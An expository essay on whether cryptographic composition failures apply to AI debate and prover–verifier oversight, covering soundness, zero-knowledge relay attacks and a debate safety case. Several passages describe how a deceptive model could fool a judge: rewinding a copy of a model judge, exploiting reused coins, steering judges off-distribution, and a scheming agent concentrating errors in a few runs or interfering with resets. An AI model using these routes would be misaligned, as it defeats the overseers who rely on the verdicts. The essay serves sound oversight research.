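# Do cryptographic composition failures carry over to AI debate and prover–verifier oversight?

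## Interactive proofs, debate and what it means to run many sessions

An interactive proof is a protocol in which one party, the prover, exchanges messages with another, the verifier, to convince it that a claim is true. The prover has far more computing power than the verifier and may be lying. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced the idea in 1985. Cryptographers now use it to check outsourced computations and to let people prove their identity without revealing a secret key. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have applied it to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for them to check directly. In this setting, the AI model is the prover, and the verifier, usually called the judge, is a person or a weaker model standing in for one.

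Cryptographers have also found protocols that are safe when the parties run one copy but unsafe when they run many. A session is one complete run of a protocol on one claim, and any developer who trained or monitored an AI system with these methods would run a very large number of sessions.

### What an interactive proof guarantees

Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to him, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts both behind his back, brings one out, hides it again, and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the same ball again or the other one. He then asks the prover whether he switched. If the colours differ, she can see the answer, but if they are the same, she can only guess and will be right half the time. A lying prover therefore has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of passing twenty rounds, each with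 a new toss. If the prover passes them all, the verifier can be confident that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself. He needs a coin that the prover cannot predict, since a prover who knew the tosses in advance could pass every round with two red balls.

Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that no cheating prover can convince him of a false claim, except with small probability. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any cheating prover can succeed. With the balls it is 1/2 after one round and 2⁻ᵏ after k rounds. Birrell and Vadhan (2009) give a formal version in *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers*. The verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning that his number of steps stays below some fixed power of the claim's length n. He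 must accept a true claim from the honest prover with probability 1. Whatever strategy the prover follows, he may accept a false claim with probability at most s(n), where s(n) ≤ 1 − 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. This bound allows an error close to 1, but running k·p(n) sessions one after another brings the error below e⁻ᵏ.

Soundness in this sense holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Many practical protocols offer a weaker guarantee. Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, proposed the word "argument" for a protocol in which the verifier's confidence rests on an assumption, for instance that the prover cannot solve a certain hard number-theoretic problem during the session. Another assumption they listed was that two provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate afterwards. The term has since narrowed and now usually means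 a protocol that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Thaler notes in a survey of the field that an argument allows "proofs" of false statements to exist, as long as finding one takes exorbitant computing power. An AI model runs on finite hardware, so an argument could be good enough for oversight if its assumption held for that model.

In cryptography the prover often has something to hide as well. She may hold a witness, the secret data that makes her claim true, and want to convince the verifier without handing it over. A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from a session beyond the truth of the claim. To make "learns nothing" precise, cryptographers look at the verifier's view, which consists of his own coin tosses and everything the prover tells him. They then ask for a simulator, an efficient algorithm that produces an equivalent view without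 ever talking to the prover. If one exists, the verifier could have written the whole conversation himself. In Birrell and Vadhan's notation, lightly adapted, every polynomial-time verifier V\* must have a polynomial-time simulator M such that, for every true claim x,

M(x, z) ≈ ⟨P(x, y), V\*(x, z)⟩

Here y is the witness, and z is any information V\* had beforehand. The angle brackets stand for the view of V\* after a session with the prover P, and ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart.

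A simulator can reproduce an honest verifier's view of the game with the balls by tossing a coin to choose "switched" or "not switched" and writing the matching reply underneath. But a dishonest verifier can show one of the two balls and then a third ball of his own. He then learns from the prover's reply whether the colours match, which he could not have worked out alone. The definition therefore covers every verifier V\*, including those who break the rules, so protocols need extra precautions to meet it.

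For such protocols, the simulator's main tool is rewinding. *On the Concurrent Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Richardson and Kilian, 1999) describes how the simulator may save the state of the verifier program, send it a message, and later return it to the saved state and send a different message. This lets the simulator produce a convincing conversation without the witness. A cheating prover still cannot do so, because a prover in a real session cannot rewind the verifier.

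Soundness protects an honest verifier from a cheating prover, and zero-knowledge protects an honest prover from a cheating verifier. A protocol can lose either guarantee and keep the other, so it matters which party a composition failure exposes. People who oversee an AI model are in the verifier's position, so they depend on soundness.

### Debate and prover–verifier games

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. This theorem is called IP = PSPACE.

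In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a protocol with two provers, called debaters. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train a model by having it play against itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go. The researchers hoped that honest play would win, which depends on the proposal's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They left the question of whether this claim holds in any particular setting to experiment.

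One of their examples is counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are up to 2ⁿ, a range far too large for the judge to search. She must also state how many lie in the lower half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice divides it in turn, Bob points again, and after about n steps they are disputing a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and test that number for primality. If Alice's original total was correct, Bob has no winning reply.

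The general theorem replaces the person with a polynomial-time algorithm H. Alice picks a statement x₀, Bob picks x₁, and so on in alternation, and Alice wins if H accepts the result. With optimal play the debate decides whether

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

that is, whether Alice has an opening that she can defend against every reply. A judge who answers alone can handle only problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. A judge who checks one model's proposed solution reaches NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. With polynomially many alternating statements the debate reaches all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues called these results analogies, since nobody expects real models to play optimally on every such problem. Their own experiment was small: two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only six of them, and its accuracy rose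 from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Soundness also means something different when there are two provers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies a version of debate in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time. Its soundness condition is that the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most s < 1/2, whatever strategy the debater defending the claim uses, provided the other debater plays the honest strategy. The definition gives no bound when both debaters are dishonest.

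In a prover–verifier game, developers train a single prover together with its verifier. Anil and colleagues introduced the idea in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied it at OpenAI to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). In each round they trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct, on problems with known answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train a larger prover, randomly assigned one of two roles. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that convinced it. The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful ones and less accurate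 on the sneaky ones. Soundness here covers only provers from the same model family and, in the experiments, only a limited set of attacks. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses this by having one model solve the problem and training a separate "translator" to turn its answer into a checkable proof.

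### Why human judgment becomes an oracle

The protocol behind IP = PSPACE relies on the computation having an exact mathematical definition. The acceptability of a contract clause has no such definition, so the only way to judge it is to ask a competent reader. Theorists model such judgments with an oracle, which anyone can query but nobody can inspect. In the formalism of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle takes a question and returns 0 or 1 in a single step, and it can also represent search results, sensor readings or the output of other software. A debater's query represents the model predicting what a person would say, while a verifier's query represents a real person giving a rating. The number of verifier queries therefore measures the human labour a session requires.

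IP = PSPACE no longer holds once the computation may consult an arbitrary oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why with the example of a computation whose output depends on every one of a great many oracle answers. A verifier facing a single prover would have to check each answer himself. In a debate, the opponent can point to a wrong answer, and the judge needs to check only that one. The PSPACE result for debate therefore still holds when an oracle is added, which is a large part of debate's appeal for oversight.

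Chen and colleagues doubt its conditions that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They show that a single prover suffices in some cases, for instance when the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers does not change the output. The verifier can then spot-check the answers.

The oracle is also an idealised judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow it to be random, to reflect the fuzziness of human opinion, but each query returns an independent random answer. A particular person, or a model imitating one, is likely to make the same mistakes across sessions.

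### Sequential, parallel and concurrent sessions

Cryptographers use "composition" for running many sessions, and distinguish three kinds by the order of the messages. In sequential composition, each session begins after the previous one ends. In parallel composition, every session's messages for one round go out before any message of the next. In concurrent composition, messages from different sessions can interleave in any order. Richardson and Kilian give the example of a verifier who takes the first step of one proof, completes a second, and uses what he learned when he returns to the first.

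With the coloured balls, the sequential case is a series of rounds with one pair. In the parallel case, the verifier shows and hides twenty pairs together and the prover answers for all of them at once. In the concurrent case, twenty games run in twenty rooms, each at its own stage. The definitions assume that a single adversary controls all the copies on the cheating side, even where they look like separate parties. How the sessions are scheduled matters even for zero-knowledge. Goldreich's *Zero-Knowledge* summarises that the property survives sequential composition if its definition includes the auxiliary input z, but in general does not survive parallel composition.

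In AI oversight, most sessions would take place during training, where each debate or attempted proof that receives a reward counts as a session. Developers usually collect a batch of episodes from a fixed version of the model and then update it, so sessions within a batch resemble parallel composition and successive batches resemble sequential composition. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. They argue that memory of past debates does not change optimal play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a debater does at least as well by treating each game separately. This argument applies to two debaters who remain opponents throughout. The judge may be the same in nearly every session, because human time is expensive and Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it decide most debates.

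Their proposal lets the debates stop after training, when the model simply answers, but later schemes continue them in deployment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the protocol on each deployed task, without human ratings, and trust one debater's output as long as the other finds no flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) goes further in a hypothetical plan for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Each of the agent's answers and actions is debated, and the developers retrain the model every k steps. When the agent finishes a research paper, a "checker" version of the model debates it n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes all n debates. If several copies of the agent worked at once, their debates would overlap in no fixed order, which is the concurrent case.

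A single debate can also contain many sessions. Buhl and colleagues picture a debate as a tree, in which every claim has supporting subclaims and every subclaim has possible objections. Judging every path would take far too much work, so the debaters follow one branch and the judge rules only on the sub-problem at its end, as with the single number in the dispute over primes. This verdict is used in place of verdicts on all the sub-debates that nobody ran, because strong debaters are expected to have foreseen how those would go. The result can be wrong even when the judge rules correctly on what he sees. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch could miss it.

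Cryptographers have proved that some protocols fail when run in many sessions. Some of these failures may also threaten debate and prover–verifier training, where a trained model is the prover and a person or another model is the judge. To tell which ones do, we need to know what connects the sessions in each failure and whose guarantee it breaks, and whether the oversight scheme has the same connection and relies on the same guarantee.

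## A zero-knowledge proof that leaks when two sessions run at once

The standard example of a composition failure is a zero-knowledge protocol that reveals nothing to a verifier with one open session but reveals the prover's whole secret to a verifier with two. The attack takes five messages, two of which the verifier copies from one session to the other.

### The attack step by step

The simplest version uses a keyed pseudorandom function, a family of functions f_K, one for each key K, that anyone holding K can compute quickly. Someone without K cannot tell the values of f_K from random strings, even if he chooses the inputs. Suppose inputs and outputs are 128 bits long. The prover holds a randomly chosen K and a secret w, and at the start of each session the verifier assigns her one of two roles.

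- In the answering role, the verifier sends any input q and the prover returns f_K(q).
- In the testing role, the prover sends a fresh random input r. If the verifier returns f_K(r), she sends him w, and otherwise she sends nothing more.

This exchange proves nothing by itself. A designer could append it to a real zero-knowledge proof, or run it alone for a trivial claim that the verifier would accept anyway.

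The verifier learns essentially nothing from a single session. If he picks the answering role, he receives a string that looks random to him, and a simulator that knows neither K nor w can send him a truly random one instead. If he picks the testing role, he has to guess a 128-bit value, which succeeds with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸. The simulator then sends a random r and nothing more, so its output differs from the real conversation only when he guesses correctly.

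Running several sessions in sequence does not help him either. He can collect values of f_K in a million earlier sessions, but each test uses a new r, and the chance that it matches an input he has already asked about is around 2⁻¹⁰⁸. He also gains nothing by asking for f_K(r) after a test, because that test is over. The simulator only has to keep a list of its answers so that it can repeat them if he repeats a question.

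With two sessions open, the verifier has the prover test him in session A and receives r. He leaves A waiting, has the prover answer in session B, and sends r as his question. The prover returns f_K(r), as the protocol requires. The verifier copies this value into session A, passes the test, and receives w.

The answer from B is useful in A because the prover uses the same key in both sessions. She could prevent this by drawing a new key for each session. She could also refuse to evaluate the function on an input she is using as a test in another session, but then every copy of her would need to know what the others were doing. Rosen (2003), in *The Round-Complexity of Black-Box Concurrent Zero-Knowledge*, calls such coordination unrealistic and undesirable, and therefore assumes that the honest prover acts independently in each session.

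### The published versions

Goldreich and Krawczyk (1990), in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, gave a version that relies on no unproven assumption, but its prover needs unlimited computing power. Instead of a key, it uses a fixed collection of 2ⁿ numbered sets, each containing 2ⁿ strings of length 4n. The members of a set look random to any efficient test, and an efficient algorithm given the number of a random set has only a negligible chance of producing a member.

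In the testing role, the prover sends a random set number i. If the verifier returns a member of set i, she gives him one bit, K(x), where K now stands for a function that no efficient algorithm can compute. In the answering role, the verifier names a set j and she returns a random member of it. As before, the verifier attacks by naming j = i in the session where she answers and passing her answer to the session where she tests. This works even if the sessions run in lockstep, because Goldreich and Krawczyk pad both roles with dummy messages until they line up.

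They also gave an example that fails when sessions run one after another, which shows why the definition of zero-knowledge had to change. Every session uses the same set for a given length n. The verifier sends a string. If it belongs to the set, the prover sends K(x), and otherwise she sends him a random member of the set. He can obtain a member in one session and send it in the next to get K(x). This protocol satisfies the original 1985 definition, under which the verifier starts with only the claim x. It fails the later definition, which allows him prior information z, because z could be a member of the set, and he could then learn K(x) in a single session.

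The later definition survives sequential composition, as Goldreich and Oren proved, because z can include everything the verifier learned in earlier sessions and the simulator can deal with one session at a time. Goldreich and Krawczyk needed their parallel example to satisfy this stronger definition, so they gave it 2ⁿ sets, too many for a z of polynomial length to contain a member of each. The version with the keyed function also requires that z be fixed before the prover draws her key. If z could contain the key, one session would be enough to extract w.

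Also in 1990, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir gave the version in which the prover is efficient. Birrell and Vadhan report that she runs in polynomial time with the help of her witness, and that the result assumes the discrete logarithm problem is hard, which means it is hard to find the exponent x from g and the remainder of gˣ after division by a large prime. They add that the proof uses only the facts that each discrete logarithm is unique and that there is a zero-knowledge proof that one knows it.

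A related protocol built by Birrell and Vadhan shows the idea most clearly. It starts from a record of two parties agreeing on a secret key over a public line. The prover knows one party's private data, so she can compute the key. The verifier first sends a bit c. If c = 0, the prover proves in zero-knowledge that she knows such private data. If c = 1, the verifier has to prove the same thing to her, and if he succeeds, she sends him the key. A single session is harmless, because anyone who can give that proof could compute the key himself. With two sessions at once, a cheating verifier can send c = 0 in one and c = 1 in the other, then relay the messages between them. One copy of the prover then convinces the other, and he gets the key without knowing any private data.

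Birrell and Vadhan point out that in cases like Goldreich and Krawczyk's, a weak verifier may use the computing power of one copy of the prover to break the protection of another. The keyed-function version shows that this kind of failure doesn't require a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover there is efficient, and her advantage over the verifier is that she holds the key.

### Why the simulator fails

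No simulator can exist for the keyed example when two sessions are open. The verifier sends r from session A to session B, the simulator answers with a random string, and the verifier copies that string back into A. To match a real conversation, the simulator would then have to send w, which it does not have. Birrell and Vadhan call their own protocol contrived, and the same is true of all these examples. With more natural protocols, the usual problem is that the simulator that worked for one session stops working for many. There may be no known attack, but the argument that the sessions are harmless no longer holds.

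Many early zero-knowledge proofs have three messages. The prover sends prepared data, the verifier asks one of two questions at random, and the prover answers. A prover without the witness can prepare for either question but not for both. The simulator also lacks the witness, so it guesses the question and rewinds the verifier if it guessed wrong, which takes two attempts on average. A soundness error of 1/2 is too high, so a designer might run k copies in parallel. A cheating prover then succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, but the simulator has to guess k questions at once and needs about 2ᵏ attempts.

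Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that a cleverer simulator of the same kind would not help. Their result covers black-box simulators, which can send messages to a verifier program and rewind it but cannot inspect its code. Three-message proofs with negligible soundness error have such a simulator only for problems that an efficient algorithm could solve without a prover. This method therefore cannot show that the parallel versions are safe, but that does not mean they leak.

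Some protocols avoid the problem by having the verifier commit to his questions before the prover sends anything, as if sealing them in an envelope. The simulator lets him reveal the questions, rewinds him to just after the commitment, and prepares for those questions. This still works in parallel composition, since every session reaches that point together.

Concurrent sessions can be nested. Suppose the verifier seals his questions in session 1 and receives the prover's message, but runs all of session 2 before opening the envelope. At the same point in session 2 he runs all of session 3, and so on. To complete session 1, the simulator has to see the envelope opened, then rewind the verifier to the prover's message and continue from there a second time. The rewound verifier has no memory of session 2 and may seal different questions when he runs it again. The simulator therefore has to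 go through session 2 twice, session 3 four times and session n a total of 2ⁿ⁻¹ times. With 40 nested sessions, it would run the innermost one about 550 billion times. Richardson and Kilian credit Dwork, Naor and Sahai's *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* with observing that nesting can cause exponential growth.

Dwork and her co-authors restored the guarantee by limiting how far an adversary can stretch the delays between messages. Richardson and Kilian's solution needs no timing assumptions, but makes the protocol longer. The verifier commits to m random numbers v₁, …, vₘ. For each i in turn, the prover commits to a number pᵢ, and the verifier then reveals vᵢ. Finally, the prover proves in zero knowledge that either her claim is true or some pᵢ equals vᵢ. In a real session, if the numbers have q bits, a match occurs with probability at most m·2⁻ᵠ, so a cheating prover gains almost nothing. The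 simulator can produce a match by rewinding at any of m places, so it can choose one where rewinding disturbs few other sessions. With k concurrent sessions, m = kᵋ is large enough for any constant ε > 0. Rosen's thesis later showed that the number of rounds need only grow slightly faster than log n, where n is a security parameter tied to the number of sessions, and that black-box simulation requires nearly as many.

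### Whose protection is lost

In all of these examples the verifier attacks the prover, whereas in AI oversight the worry is that the prover, the model, will get a false claim accepted. The attack does not help it do so. Dwork, Naor and Sahai make the same distinction when they write that concurrent interactions "remain proofs but may fail to remain zero-knowledge". A judge who learned w from a model would know more about the model, and his verdict on its claims would be no less reliable. Whether soundness holds over many sessions is a separate question, as is the risk to a model that has confidential data to protect.

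One way a leak can lead to a wrongful acceptance is through the identification schemes Rosen describes, in which Alice proves who she is by showing that she knows a secret. A dishonest verifier who extracts the secret can later pass himself off as Alice to another verifier, who treats knowledge of the secret as evidence of identity. A debate judge rules on the content of an argument, so nobody could win a debate merely by learning something a debater had kept private. The same danger would arise if an oversight scheme used a secret to establish which model was speaking.

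Relaying messages may even be useful to an overseer. In the examples, a weak verifier answers a question from one copy of a powerful prover by putting it to another copy. A person checking a model could do much the same by opening a second session and asking the model about a point raised in the first. But the examples assume that the prover follows the protocol, and a model trying to deceive its judge could lie in both sessions.

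### Simulating a person

The zero-knowledge guarantee is also harder to interpret when the verifier is a person. The claim that he could have produced the conversation himself is literally true only if someone can run the simulator. The simulators described above depend on rewinding the verifier, and nobody can rewind a human judge, who would remember earlier messages and let them affect his answers to new ones.

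The theorem can still apply in principle, because the definition covers every efficient verifier program. If a person's behaviour amounts to such a program, a simulator for it exists mathematically. But no one has the program or can produce the simulated conversation. The theorem is therefore about a mathematical model of the judge, and it applies to him only to the extent that he resembles that model.

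A human judge can carry out the attack even though a person can't be rewound, because only the argument that a protocol is safe requires rewinding. In the keyed example, a cheating verifier has to keep two sessions open and copy two strings, which a person can do by hand.

A result that can be computed in polynomial time may also be far beyond what a person could work out. Suppose a claim has n = 10,000 symbols and the simulator needs n³ steps, or 10¹². A computer that performs a billion steps per second finishes in about 17 minutes, while a person who performs one step per second needs some 32,000 years. Yet by the definition, the person would learn nothing from a session that gave them the result. A stricter notion called precise zero-knowledge requires the simulator's running time to stay close to the time the verifier actually spent. It would suit a human judge better, although it still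 measures the judge's effort in program steps.

Modelling the judge as a polynomial-time machine may also underestimate a person, whose judgment debate theorists represent as an oracle. A simulator would also have to query the oracle to learn how the judge replies to each message it tries. Zero-knowledge would then mean that the judge could have produced the conversation himself if people had first answered extra questions, possibly an enormous number of them. Limiting the simulator's running time does little to make this reassuring, because human labour is the scarce resource.

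### Simulating a model

These objections largely disappear if the judge is a model. A developer can copy and rewind a model, and so can actually run the simulator, whose output shows what the judge would have seen without the prover. The definition's limit on computing time also makes sense for a verifier that is a program.

A polynomial-time simulation can still be impractical. Each time Richardson and Kilian's simulator has to commit to a number in an unfinished proof, it starts 100k² trial runs, where k is the number of concurrent sessions. With a thousand sessions, that is 100 million runs of the judge for a single message, which no developer would do if the judge were a large language model.

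Developers may not need a simulator of this kind, because they control the judge and can rule out the worst case, in which one adversary directs all the verifiers. If each session has its own copy of the judge, and the copies share no memory and cannot exchange messages, none of them can relay r. A simulator can also rewind one copy without disturbing the rest. The guarantee for a single session then carries over to many, at least if the prover is efficient, as a trained model is. This separation is harder to enforce with a human judge, because a person judging two debates at once brings the same memory to both.

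A judge that is easy to rewind weakens soundness, which relies on the prover being unable to rewind the verifier. A prover with her own copy of a model judge can rewind that copy. In Richardson and Kilian's protocol, she could run the copy forward with the same random bits, read v₁, and commit to p₁ = v₁ in the real session. She could then complete the final proof for any claim, even a false one.

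A human judge is safer in this respect because the prover can practise only on an imitation of him. For a model judge, the developer has to draw new random bits for every session and keep them hidden from the prover, so that the prover's copy of the judge asks different questions from the real one. A judge that uses no randomness gives the same verdict in a rehearsal as in the session.

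## Many sessions before a judge with fresh randomness and no secrets

People who oversee an AI model rely on soundness, which survives many sessions much better than zero-knowledge does. If the verifier runs a public program, holds no secrets and uses fresh randomness in every session, a cheating prover gains nothing from having other sessions open. Micali and Reyzin explain in *Soundness in the Public-Key Model* that a prover who could exploit many verifiers could also fool a single one by simulating the others herself.

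### Why other sessions do not help a cheating prover

Suppose a cheating prover P\* opens k sessions, interleaves their messages as she likes, and picks the claim for each session as she goes along. Let s be the soundness error of one session, and pᵢ the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim in session i. The proof turns P\* into a prover Pᵢ who faces only one real verifier. Pᵢ runs P\* as a program on her own computer and connects its session i to the real verifier, passing the messages back and forth. In the other k − 1 sessions she plays the verifier herself, by running his public program with coins she tosses. P\* sees exactly what it would see in k real sessions, so the real verifier still accepts a false claim with probability pᵢ. But he is taking part in a single session, where no prover succeeds with probability above s. Hence pᵢ ≤ s for every i, and

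Pr[the verifier accepts at least one false claim] ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ k·s

The sum in the middle is also the expected number of false claims the judge accepts. Adding the probabilities is valid even if successes in different sessions are positively correlated.

The relay attack on the keyed protocol worked because the second session gave the attacker access to a key he lacked. Here the other sessions contain only a public program and coins independent of those in session i. An argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Since Pᵢ does the work of P\* and of k − 1 verifiers, s has to hold for an argument against a prover with that much computing power.

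In a debate, the cheating debater faces a judge and an opponent. The definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues bounds the error only when the opponent plays honestly, so Pᵢ must run copies of the honest opponent as well as of the judge. She can if the opponent also has no secrets, keeps no memory between sessions and uses fresh randomness. The judge's questions to people don't prevent this in the theory, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the debaters query the same oracle and treat each answer as an independent random draw.

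The bound covers only sessions with an honest opponent. If d of the k debates have a dishonest opponent, nothing limits the errors in those, and the expected number of false claims accepted can reach d + (k − d)·s. With a million debates and an error rate s of one in a thousand, a dishonest opponent in 1% of the debates raises the limit from 1,000 to nearly 11,000. Self-play training uses one model for both sides, so whatever makes it dishonest as an opponent in one debate will probably make it dishonest in many.

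The two sides' computing power also matters in a newer protocol. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time, even if both know that it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having one debater, Alice, split a claim into subclaims and the other, Bob, give each a probability. Alice wins only if she can show that one of his probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. Bob then needs computing power comparable to Alice's, and the proof constructs him by playing Alice repeatedly against herself. If Alice pooled the computing power of a thousand sessions in one debate, she would be stronger than her single-session budget suggests, and Bob would need comparable power. The theorem is also new, and three of the researchers found and corrected an error in an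 earlier version.

### Coins, memory and a judge that the prover can run

In the proof, Pᵢ replaces real verifiers with copies she runs herself. This works only if each verifier tosses fresh coins, remembers nothing from other sessions, and runs a program she can run too.

If the verifier reuses his coin tosses, a prover can learn them from his rejections. For example, if he uses the same twenty tosses in every session, the prover with two red balls can guess until he rejects her, note the toss she guessed wrong, and start again. After at most twenty rejections she knows every toss and can pass. Micali and Reyzin call a protocol resettably sound if it withstands a prover who can restart the verifier with the same coins, and they prove that a protocol can be sound in concurrent sessions without being resettably sound.

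A model judge can easily end up in this position. A language model that always picks its most probable next word uses no randomness, and one run with the same random seed each time reuses the same randomness. Against a judge without randomness, the best possible prover either has an argument that always works for a given false claim or has none. The judge's error on that claim is therefore 0 or 1, so an error rate such as one in a thousand can only be an average over claims or a result for the particular provers tested.

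If the protocol uses coins, the verifier can avoid this by drawing new ones for each session, or by applying a keyed pseudorandom function to the conversation so far, so that changing a message changes the coins. *On the Composition of Public-Coin Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (2011) proves that pseudorandom coins give a form of resettable soundness in protocols where the verifier sends only coin tosses, provided the parties repeat them enough times in parallel. But a judge who uses a pseudorandom function has a key to protect, and lasting secrets cause problems of their own once provers can learn from his verdicts.

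Software can toss the protocol's coins for a human judge, but nobody can make his judgment fresh, because he remembers earlier sessions. A debater could persuade him of a doubtful premise in one debate and rely on it in a later one. The error s describes a judge who hasn't been through the first debate, so it doesn't cover the second. Memory can also protect him, since he may recognise a trick he has seen before, but the proof doesn't account for that. A model judge that starts every session with an empty context fully meets the condition until the developer retrains it on earlier cases, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifier between rounds. Each retrained version needs its own estimate of s.

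Even a judge without memory can become less reliable if the questions change. A commenter on the online version of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) debate safety case worried that debaters might, by accident or on purpose, steer a simulated human judge toward questions on which nobody had checked its answers. In reply, the team suggested looking for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions differ too much from those that people usually get right.

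For the third condition, the proof needs s to hold against a prover that has a copy of the judge, because Pᵢ is such a prover. The model itself doesn't need a copy, which an overseer would rather not give it. If testers measure an error of one in a thousand using models that know little about the judge, that figure may not hold over a million sessions in which models learn where the judge goes wrong. If the judge is a fixed model, the developer can give testers its weights and let them search for its weaknesses before measuring s, keeping only each session's coins hidden. Nobody can run this test on a human judge.

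### What the bound permits

If all the conditions hold and the error is one in a thousand, the judge may accept 1,000 false claims over a million sessions without violating the guarantee. The bound k·s on the chance of at least one error is then 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Cryptographers can avoid this by adding a few rounds. Twenty rounds with the coloured balls leave an error of about one in a million, so if a million dishonest provers each tried once, the chance that at least one got through would be about 60%. Twenty-seven rounds bring it below 1%. The soundness error in cryptographic definitions usually shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in the length of the claim, so multiplying it by a polynomial number of sessions makes no practical difference.

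In AI oversight, lowering the error may require more human work, though in theory one debate needs very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge must read from the question and the transcript together. It represents the disputed computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. In a step called cross-examination, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, then its value and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with g gates, that is log₂ g + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion gates.

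This method works for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, and the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The researchers estimate about 20 bits for a million-bit question. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge needs at least log₂ n bits. Allowing the judge to flip coins and be wrong a third of the time saves at most three bits.

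Most of these bits only encode where to look. The judge decides whether one gate is right, so the number of real judgments is closer to one. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose procedure is a known, deterministic circuit. The paper leaves open the cases where the judge is an opaque language model or the computation depends on human values. The earlier protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues are measured by the number of questions put to people, and they need only a constant number per debate, however long the computation.

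At one judgment per debate and one minute per judgment, a million debates would take about 16,700 hours, or eight people working for a year. A large developer could afford that. But when a single judgment settles a debate, the debate's error rate cannot be lower than the judge's error rate on the question the debaters have led them to. Reducing that rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million would take more judgments per claim, and it would work only if the mistakes in those judgments were largely unrelated.

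### A safety case with a budget for errors

In their 2025 debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues accept that some errors will remain and argue that these need not be dangerous. The case concerns a hypothetical research agent inside an AI company and depends on four claims. First, training has brought the debating models close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing its behaviour. Second, at such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Third, continued training during deployment keeps that fraction below a slightly larger ε. Fourth, the company uses the agent only where errors at that rate cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

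The share ε′ plays the same role as s but is a weaker guarantee, because it is an average over the questions the model receives. The prover–estimator protocol, which Buhl and colleagues had in mind, also aims for correct answers to almost all questions drawn from some distribution. If the questions keep coming from that distribution, the expected number of errors is still ε′ times the number of questions, but the errors could all fall on the questions that matter most.

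Online training handles the drift. If the company updates the models every u steps, a new kind of misbehaviour that the debates catch lasts only until an update removes it. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and T the total number of steps. If the training signal were perfect, the loss compared with an aligned system would be of order ρu√T. With errors in the signal it becomes

ρu√T + ρε′T

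The first term, divided by T, shrinks as deployment goes on, while the second stays at ρε′ per step. The second term is the k·s of the composition proof, with a loss assigned to each error.

Buhl and colleagues, using Paul Christiano's definition, call a setting low-stakes if ρu is small compared with everything at stake, so that a few bad decisions between updates do little damage. To argue that the research agent works in such a setting, they place it in an offline data centre, where it works on a question for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Sabotaging the research takes some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and the company has to show that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses each error as harmfully as it can.

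Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, the error rate ε is one in a thousand and Z is 10. A run then contains two errors on average, and if they fall at random, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000. But if ε is an average over many runs, a scheming agent could keep to it by making no errors in four runs and ten in the fifth, and so succeed in one run out of five. The argument therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, or some evidence that the agent cannot concentrate its errors in a few runs. The resets serve this purpose by preventing one run from passing anything to the next. Buhl and colleagues concede that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without contact because the same underlying system is at work in each.

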